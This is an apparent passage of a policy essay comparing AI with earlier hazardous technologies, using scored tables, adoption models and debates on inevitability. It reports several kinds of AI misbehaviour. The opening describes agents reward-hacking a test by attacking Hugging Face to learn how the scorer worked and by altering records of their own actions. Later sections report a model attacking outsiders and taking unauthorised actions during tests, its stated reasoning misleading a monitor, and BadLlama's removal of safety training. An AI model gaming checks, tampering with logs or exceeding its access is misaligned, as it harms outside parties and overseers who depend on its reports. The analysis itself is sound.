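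The attack on Hugging Face was an extreme case of this, which researchers call reward hacking. According to Forlini, the agents had found a way to produce the answer to any problem in the test without solving it as the designers intended. To avoid detection by the automatic scorer, they attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked, and they altered the records of their own actions. The hardest 22% of the problems, some of which may be impossible, made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed.

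A customer who hires an AI agent to fix a program could face a similar deception on a smaller scale. If the program passes its tests, the customer can't easily tell whether the agent fixed the fault or worked around the tests. OpenAI reports that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that figure excludes any it hasn't observed. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models with human feedback, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that models are learning to game their grading, Forbes Australia reported.

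How well buyers can judge the quality of AI output depends on the task. A mathematician can check a proof with a program, however persuasive the proof sounds. Someone who asks a chatbot about a persistent cough is like Akerlof's used-car buyer, who can't tell a good car from a bad one, or is worse off, because the chatbot's seller may not know the quality either.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the most favourable case because crashes are hard to hide. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on comparable trips, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The analysis is Waymo's own, but crashes leave injured people, police reports and insurance claims that others can check.

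The record is still too short to show whether the cars prevent deaths. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had only about three over that distance, and chance could easily double or halve such a small number.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month, the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops.

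California officials restricted Waymo's cars before anyone was hurt, and only on the roads where the cars had driven badly. By contrast, the first federal standards for cars came 26 years after DeHaven's warning. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways too, the restriction puts some passengers at greater risk, because they will now travel with a human driver. But the state can lift the restriction as quickly as it imposed it.

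### How long faults stay hidden, and whether anyone can undo them

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within days of learning about a problem. Finding the problem took longer in the 2026 incidents. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack, a week after the attack peaked and four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Google confirmed in September what Gemini had done in May.

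A developer can easily overlook an incident in its own records, as Anthropic did. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents on 30 July. It had used AI to assemble the runs for review, and the AI missed some. In August, while collecting material for METR, the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

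Delays of up to seven months are short compared with the decades that asbestos took. But break-ins leave logs, unlike the slower effects AI might have. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention addiction and the loss of expertise among the effects they couldn't count. If people who learn to write or program with AI never acquire certain skills, it might take a decade to find out, and proving it would require a comparison group that had not used AI.

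Reversibility differs most clearly between models that developers host themselves and models whose weights they publish. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has a copy can run the model without asking the developer, and nobody can recall the copies. People with a copy may also be able to remove the developer's safeguards. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training from one of Meta's published models for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

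Published weights are therefore a little like CFCs in the upper atmosphere, because nobody can recall them. Unlike CFCs, a model does no damage merely by existing, and an old model matters less as newer defences appear. Defenders can use open models too. During the July attack, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model running on its own computers, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Publishing weights is most dangerous when a model can help with something that defenders can't quickly block, such as making a biological weapon.

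### How many actors would have to agree

Few companies can build the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, with Meta and several Chinese companies behind them. Even fewer companies supply the chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train large models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Vermeer's comparison of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering found that governments control physical assets much more easily than information. Uranium, for example, was easier to monitor than encryption software. For the same reason, chips are easier to monitor than model weights.

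This bottleneck applies only to the newest models, because the cost of reaching any given level keeps falling. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review article, cites a forecast by Paul Scharre for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which a proposed Californian law would have applied. Scharre expected the cost to drop from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029, or by about 27.5% a year:

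cost after t years = $155 million × 0.725^t

At that rate, the cost would fall below $10 million after eight and a half years, and hundreds of companies and most governments could afford it. The cost may fall faster than forecast, since Anthropic reportedly trained a model of nearly that size by early 2025 for a few tens of millions of dollars. An agreement among a handful of companies could delay a dangerous ability but couldn't keep it scarce for long.

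Rivalry between the United States and China makes even the small group hard to bring together. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of using the outputs of American models on an industrial scale to train their own. Chinese officials defended this as a standard technique, according to Reuters. The best models with published weights are Chinese and only some months behind the leading American models, so an American company that slows down alone can't expect to give the world much more time.

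### The proposals to slow down

Two of the leading developers have asked for limits anyway. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up, and that commercial incentives can make the risks worse. A second essay followed on 30 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its five principles for legislation:

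- developers must assess the risks of their models
- outsiders test and audit them
- evaluators work inside the companies with the same access as employees
- a speed limit prevents AI from taking over its own improvement
- developers pace their progress more generally

Anthropic also took some steps alone. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable. Smaller-scale research continues, as does its competitors' work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

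OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on the limits and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported. Such a limit needs a unit of measurement, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

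perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word (strictly, each word fragment) that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better one that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. Calculating perplexity takes little computing power and doesn't require a panel of judges.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with his company's figures and an offer to collaborate, but he had serious objections to a limit on perplexity. He said that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is a particular problem because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary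 text, so the limit would favour the kind of training in which reward hacking arises.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself. He points out that when Anthropic called for a slower race, it was leading that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November went further, calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and criticising it for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally.

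Self-interest doesn't make a proposal bad, since DuPont and the large oil refiners also had commercial reasons to support limits on CFCs and lead. But in both cases a government wrote the rules and could punish anyone who broke them. Neither pacing proposal has a penalty yet, or an equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. The British government wants international agreement on four "guardrails" and plans to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when it leads the G20 group of large economies, according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a written answer to an MP. For now, the number of actors counts heavily against AI.

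### Is there a safer substitute?

The most promising substitute is the same kind of model with better training. Anthropic rebuilt the situation in which Mythos 5 had attacked outsiders, then ran Mythos 5 and newer models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. More training exercises aimed at good conduct reduced one of the underlying faults, a tendency to misread evidence in whatever way let the model continue its task. Anthropic can also sell the newer models, so in this case it can profit from improving safety.

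These results may not hold on the real internet, because before doing anything harmful the models always stated, correctly, that the rebuilt situation was a simulation. A model that attacks outsiders in 30% of such runs is also not a safe substitute.

Some precautions take little effort. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. Doing so would not prevent every incident, because some tests give the model internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes one such test, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

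A more radical substitute would be AI that doesn't act on its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates probabilities but has no goals. It could also check the plans of other systems. Nobody has shown that such a system can match today's agents, and customers pay for agents because they get things done without supervision. It resembles ethanol in the 1920s, a plausible alternative that the leading company had little reason to develop. For narrower jobs such as driving a taxi, a specialised system that can't write malicious software may be good enough.

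Whether an AI developer profits from safety depends on what customers can see. Suppose a developer delays a model's release by six weeks to remove training tasks that reward cheating. If customers can tell the difference, the developer may win enough business to make up for the delay. Otherwise, it loses six weeks of sales to competitors and gets nothing in return.

### Who controls the evidence

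AI developers hold most of the evidence about their models and decide how much of it outsiders see. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in the industry, including in how companies acquire data, test models before release and track their effects afterwards. Outside experts have since gained much more access, but the companies set the terms.

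METR's work with Anthropic is the best example of both. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk from AI that automates AI research and found that the assessment did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with too few participants. Anthropic had the right to veto a later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but removed nothing from it.

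In November, METR published a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the increase. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

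A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full report. Anthropic refused on 4 December, in a letter from its head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White explained that the missing material could help other developers move faster, and accepted that leaving it out "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is better than Ethyl's, since publishing research secrets could speed up the race. But it doesn't explain why elected representatives couldn't read the report in private.

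OpenAI let METR and Redwood read about 1,300 transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, including the agents' private reasoning, and METR called this an excellent precedent. But OpenAI asked them to study only the period from 7 to 13 July, and the activity that led to the attack had begun in May. OpenAI's own report left out the instructions it had given the agents.

Sometimes the developer doesn't understand the evidence either. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Its researchers later restarted Mythos 5 from points mid-attack and edited what it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made hardly any difference, and the model stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have relied so much on the model's own account. The model's stated reasoning had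 also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, and its pre-release checks had not revealed a fault this severe. Some of the tests that AI safety needs don't exist yet, unlike tests for lead in children, which Ethyl could have run.

Governments have begun to demand more of AI developers. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, though this depends on its relationships with the developers. In the United States, three states have passed AI laws. The Paypers summarises them in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), as does the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

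| State | In force | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

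The Illinois audits could matter most, because *Boiler Wrecks* warns that developers who assess their own risks may comply only superficially. The reporting deadlines are useful, but they don't help when a company hasn't noticed an incident, as when Anthropic overlooked one for seven months. New York's penalties are also small. Its law covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of that revenue.

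### The scores

These scores use the same signs as the historical ones. The last column rates confidence that the row would stay roughly the same after another year of evidence. Confidence is lowest for delay, since slow effects on skills or children would not have appeared yet, and for substitutes, since hardly anyone has tried to build the more radical ones. The "released weights" column covers only what publishing a model adds to the other risks.

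| | Chatbots | Driverless taxis | Autonomous agents | Released weights | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | ± Mostly users | ± Passengers and other road users | − Outside companies so far | − Anyone a user attacks | Medium |
| Can buyers see it? | ± Crude faults, not subtle ones | + Crashes are public | − Agents can fake success | ± Users can test, but miss things | Medium |
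| Time to appear | ± Days for flattery, unknown for lost skills | + At once | ± Days to months | ± Whenever somebody misuses them | Low |
| Can it be undone? | ± Model yes, effects on users perhaps not | ± Software yes, injuries no | ± Model yes, stolen data no | − Nobody can recall copies | High |
| Who must agree | + Each developer can fix its own | + One state, one company | − Rival companies and countries | − Everyone able to publish a model | Medium |
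| Substitute, and who profits | + Rival chatbots | + Human drivers, rival firms | ± Better training, if customers notice | ± Hosted models, which their owners sell | Low |
| Who controls the evidence | − Mostly developers | ± Company data, public crashes | − Developers and invited outsiders | + Anyone can study the model | Medium |

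## Whether the historical pattern carries over to AI

Leaded petrol, CFCs and asbestos all harmed people for decades before governments dealt with them. Societies survived the harm, learned from it and still had the power to act. Autonomous AI agents score nearly as badly on the seven features as those products did. People who accept this comparison can still disagree about whether late correction would be good enough for AI, and even about whether anyone can steer AI at all.

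### Is there time to correct AI?

*AI as Normal Technology*, a paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and predicts that it will transform the economy over decades. Inventing a better model is only the first step. Somebody then has to build a product around it, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change. A hospital that buys diagnostic software, however good, still has to train its staff and satisfy its regulators.

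In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan contrasted a claim that 40% of American adults were using generative AI with an estimate that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users tried them on any given day. But use can change quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, and the use of reasoning models rose dramatically.

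Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it rather than when developers create it, so society has many chances to intervene without slowing research. If they are right, Collingridge's dilemma is less severe, because people can learn about AI's effects before much depends on it.

The break-ins of 2026 are the best evidence against this, because the models did harm during tests, with no customer involved. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms also does not slow down criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that misuse needs a separate argument. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they rely on resilience, meaning many defences spread across society. They consider it more robust than trying to keep dangerous models from people who would misuse them, which depends on a single chokepoint.

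Time also helps only if people use it, and the American government wasted decades on leaded petrol. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, partly answer this objection. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they now call for "dramatic institutional change". For instance, if AI finds new drugs quickly but clinical trials remain slow, they want to know how to speed up the trials without losing their benefits. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and people who treat existing institutions as fixed.

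This position is about how fast AI spreads, not how capable it becomes, so an impressive new model would not refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself by automating AI research. Kapoor and colleagues report that in their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. They see a widening gap between how agents perform on such work and on tasks with easily checked answers, which fits METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving faster on well-defined tasks. If agents began to do open-ended research that experts accepted, and heavily regulated fields such as medicine then changed within a year or two, the argument that there will be decades to adapt would largely fail.

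### Is the course already set?

Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written* (2025) compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, and says barriers can only delay the water. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argues that agents able to replace workers are inevitable because they will be much more useful than tools that only assist workers.

*Technocalvinism*, by Luke Drago, quotes much of Mechanize's evidence before attacking it. Civilisations that had no contact with each other invented many of the same things, such as irrigation and writing. Mechanize estimates that the computing power needed for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. Mechanize accepts that governments restricted nuclear power, but thinks they could do so only because coal and gas were available. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and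 many countries built them.

The point about substitutes is the strongest part of the argument, and it fits the contrast between CFCs and antibiotics. If AI can do almost any job more cheaply than a person, a country that gives up AI will fall behind.

Drago replies that societies often leave useful inventions unused. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. Some historians blame the lack of suitable draught animals, though Drago points out that people can push a cart. He also cites renewable energy, which governments supported while it was too expensive to compete. The earlier evidence on solar panels supports him, since subsidies explain a large part of their fall in price. Mechanize could answer that cheap solar power would have arrived eventually, but Drago objects that a claim with no deadline can never be proved wrong. The company could also say that any technology people managed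 to restrain was not decisive enough to count.

Even if a technology is inevitable, its timing and form may not be. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, compares this to the end of the British Empire. Britain was probably going to lose its large colonies whatever anyone did, but Canada became independent gradually and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions had to leave their homes. Similarly, engineers in the 1920s were probably going to build high-compression engines, but they could have prevented engine knock with ethanol instead of the lead that affected children for the next half-century.

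Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, makes a broader objection in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. He accepts that humanity is badly coordinated now but thinks it is becoming more able to act deliberately. A civilisation that could do so could choose among technologies. This trend is hard to measure, though, and competition between the United States and China is a reason to doubt that it will continue fast enough to matter for AI.

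Mechanize also believes the automated future will be very good, but according to *Water Above the Ocean*, it gives this claim only a paragraph and a half and no real argument. Even if automation were inevitable, that would not be evidence that it will turn out well, since companies also produced leaded petrol by following their incentives.

Mechanize has already named AI as a technology that people can't hold back, so its prediction can be tested. If rival countries agreed to limit autonomous agents and kept to the limit for twenty years, even though each could have profited by breaking it, determinism would look wrong. Mechanize's optimism about what happens by default would look wrong if output soared while the people AI had replaced grew poorer.

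### Conditions that AI may remove

Past corrections happened in societies that had survived the harm. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom questions whether societies always will survive it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing how to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

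His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Real bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, but physicists had no guarantee of that before they investigated. Suppose each person able to build such a bomb has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year:

chance of at least one attack in a year = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^(number of people able to attack)

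The chance is about 0.1% with 1,000 such people and about 63% with a million. The risk can grow simply because the technology becomes cheap enough for more people to use, even if nobody becomes more violent. AI models become cheaper when developers publish their weights and the cost of training falls.

Bostrom argues that such a technology would almost certainly bring disaster unless governments could stop nearly every potential attacker and cooperate reliably with one another. He discusses very extensive surveillance as one way to do this, but recognises that it could support tyranny. He does not claim to have shown that such a technology is possible.

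Critics can reply that defences improve as well. A model that helps someone design a virus may also help others detect it and develop a vaccine. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay on government intervention warns that policymakers who neglect resilience may later have to take harsher, less effective measures. The disagreement depends largely on whether attack or defence improves faster, and the answer could differ between hacking and biological weapons, because software companies can send out a repair overnight but vaccinating a population takes months.

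History is little help in judging Bostrom's claim that there may be "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them. Every technology in the historical record was survivable, but nobody would be here to study the record if one had not been. Civilisation's survival so far suggests that black balls are not common, but it is weak evidence that there are none.

In a second paper, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, institutions will have less reason to look after people. The changes can reinforce each other. For example, firms that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for favourable laws, while a state that gets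 its revenue from those firms has less reason to listen to everyone else. This could happen without a sudden catastrophe or an AI rebellion, through steps that might each look sensible to whoever takes them.

*Water Above the Ocean* reaches a similar conclusion from the "resource curse", the tendency of states with plentiful natural resources to care more about controlling them than about treating citizens well. A government that earned its income from data centres might behave the same way. That would weaken several forces behind past corrections. Consumers stopped buying CFC sprays, parents campaigned against lead, and voters pressed Congress for clean air. Companies and politicians cared about these people partly because of their money and votes.

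But people can keep political power after they stop working. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Norway earns a great deal from oil, yet remains one of the world's most democratic countries. Many past corrections also came from scientists, courts and rival companies, which didn't depend on the bargaining power of ordinary workers. Supporters of the paper can answer that pensioners live in states that still depend on younger workers, and that Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil. Both answers suggest that strong political rights are worth securing before AI replaces much labour, because they would be harder to win afterwards.

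If AI sharply reduced workers' share of national income in several countries, but citizens there kept their living standards and their ability to change governments, that would be good evidence against gradual disempowerment. Evidence against Bostrom's worry would be harder to get. Many years in which powerful models were freely available and defenders blocked every serious attack would count against it, but one successful attack could outweigh those years.

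### What can society learn by waiting?

People who can't tell which of these accounts is right might prefer to adopt AI slowly until they know more. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model when this makes sense. Their model differs from Acemoglu's model of misdirected innovation, which is about what scientists work on.

In the model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have very harmful uses. If it does, a "disaster" arrives at an unknown date. Every sector then wants to switch back, but some can't, and they continue to do damage forever. The damage grows as the technology becomes more powerful.

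Waiting provides information because each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If one is, the average wait is 20 years, which means a yearly rate of 5%. After t years without one:

chance that a disaster is still coming = 0.2e^(−0.05t) ÷ (0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8)

This gives about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. A sector should switch when the extra output it would produce this year exceeds the expected cost of getting stuck:

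αQ(N) − Q(O) > μλη × [Q(O) ÷ (ρ − g(O)) − (α − δ)Q(N) ÷ (ρ − g(N))]

N is the new technology and O the old one. Q is a technology's quality, g its growth rate, and α how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η the chance that the sector can't switch back. The expression in square brackets is the total future loss to a stuck sector, including damage of δ per unit of quality. Later losses count for less, at a discount rate of ρ.

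Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the sectors using the technology would get stuck, so μλη starts at 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5% a year. This rate is small, but it is multiplied by a permanent loss. The least dangerous sectors should switch first and the others later, as disaster comes to seem less likely. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years, and their formula implies that no sector should switch for roughly the first 18.

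If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take even longer, almost 60 years. This is the model's most surprising result, and the 4% discount rate largely explains it. Damage that starts at $1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026) = $71 at 2.6% growth and 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.038) = $500 at 3.8%. The benefits of a safe technology grow just as much, but a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. The 60-year figure therefore depends heavily on the gap of 0.2 percentage points between the growth rate and the discount rate, and nobody knows either rate precisely.

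Several other assumptions favour waiting. One is that the damage in each sector is at least as large as everything the new technology produces there. Acemoglu and Lensman find that if the damage is smaller, faster improvement should speed up adoption. Another is that the two technologies start out equally good, so very little is lost by delaying at first. If the new one were already more than 25% better, the least dangerous sectors would switch immediately under the same formula.

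Private companies would adopt a new technology sooner than is best for society, because they count only the damage they expect to pay for. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each sector could correct this, if officials knew the damage in each. A simpler policy would let low-risk sectors adopt the technology freely and make high-risk ones wait.

### A two-period example and the cost of delay

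The most important assumption may be that society learns about a technology's harms at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harm shows up only through use. A two-period example based on his model shows how much this difference matters.

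Suppose a technology would bring $10 billion of benefits in each of two periods, with a 20% chance that it also does $40 billion of damage per period. Its expected value per period is 10 − 0.2 × 40 = $2 billion. Society can adopt it everywhere now or wait until the second period. For simplicity, future money counts as much as present money. If society finds out that the technology is harmful, it never starts using it, or stops if it still can. The table gives the expected value of each choice in billions of dollars.

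| How people learn about the harm | Can they undo adoption? | Adopt now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| By studying it while time passes | No | 4 | 8 |
| By studying it while time passes | Yes | 10 | 8 |
| Only by using it | No | 4 | 2 |
| Only by using it | Yes | 10 | 2 |

In the first row, adopting now yields an expected $2 billion in each period. Waiting yields nothing at first, but by the second period everyone knows the truth, so there is an 80% chance of gaining $10 billion and no chance of damage. Waiting therefore gives up an expected $2 billion in the first period and avoids an expected loss of $6 billion in the second. In all the other rows, adopting immediately is better.

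Society can also adopt the technology in only part of the economy. If the chance of discovering the harm in the third row equals the share of the economy using the technology, adopting it in two thirds of the economy at first is worth about $4.7 billion, more than either choice in the table. A trial on that scale is likely to reveal the harm, and the remaining third of the economy can still avoid it.

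Delay has a cost even when it is the right choice. If the technology is safe, everyone loses $10 billion by waiting. In the first row, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above about 14%. At 10%, adopting now is worth $12 billion and waiting is worth $9 billion. Delaying AI could mean lost income and diseases that go uncured for longer. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI*, an opinion article, accepts that a pause may be advisable but argues that the fears behind it should rest on more than speculation.

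AI companies have discovered problems both through testing and after release. Anthropic found its models' break-ins in test records, while OpenAI recognised ChatGPT's flattery only after release. This supports releasing AI quickly where a company can reverse its mistakes, and more cautiously when it publishes weights or deploys agents that control important equipment. Gans notes that laboratory tests are least reliable when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour, which makes AI's effects on children hard to judge that way.

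The model also assumes a single planner who decides for the whole economy. A company that waits alone gives society very little extra time, as forecasters concluded about Anthropic's six-week delay.

The argument for slow adoption would be much weaker if developers found most of the serious faults only after release and could undo the damage quickly. It would also be weaker if a few years of restricted use produced no better tests or defences than unrestricted use, because waiting helps only if people learn something from it.

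### What analogies can prove

All four positions draw on comparisons with earlier technologies. These arguments infer that because AI shares a feature with an earlier technology, it will have the same result. This works only if the feature caused the earlier result and nothing about AI prevents it from doing so again. The *Oman Observer* article mentions Thomas Midgley's leaded petrol and CFCs as reasons people worry about AI. But two famous failures by one inventor can't show how often useful products do serious damage.

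The Montreal Protocol is one case, but it is enough to disprove the claim that countries never give up a profitable technology together. It doesn't show that they will do so with AI, and it doesn't refute Mechanize's narrower claim about technologies without substitutes.

Nuclear weapons are among the most common comparisons for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that a bomb has one main use while AI has thousands, that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies develop it. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that people can still use the comparison to borrow concepts, warn against policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

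In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and one of the reviewed studies concludes that Soviet leaders saw it as a way to preserve America's lead. Countries that are behind in AI could object to a limit on new models for the same reason. The study contrasts the plan with the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and each had an interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb.

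Another study in the review uses the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, to argue against leaving AI safety work until the last moment. Soviet spies obtained important secrets despite strict security, so a leading AI developer might also have only a short time before its rivals caught up. This argument could hold even if AI has little in common with nuclear weapons, but it would fail if AI developers could protect their secrets better than Los Alamos did.

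We can't determine from the review how often nuclear comparisons mislead people, because Hatz included only works that made recommendations for AI. A paper that found the comparison useless and recommended nothing would not have qualified. Policymakers will probably keep using the analogy, which Hatz considers a good reason to keep examining it.

Comparisons are most useful when they identify a mechanism that people can check. Insurance could make AI agents safer, as it did boilers, if courts made developers pay for break-ins and victims discovered them quickly. It is unlikely to protect people from a slow loss of skills, because nobody would know who should pay or when the loss began.
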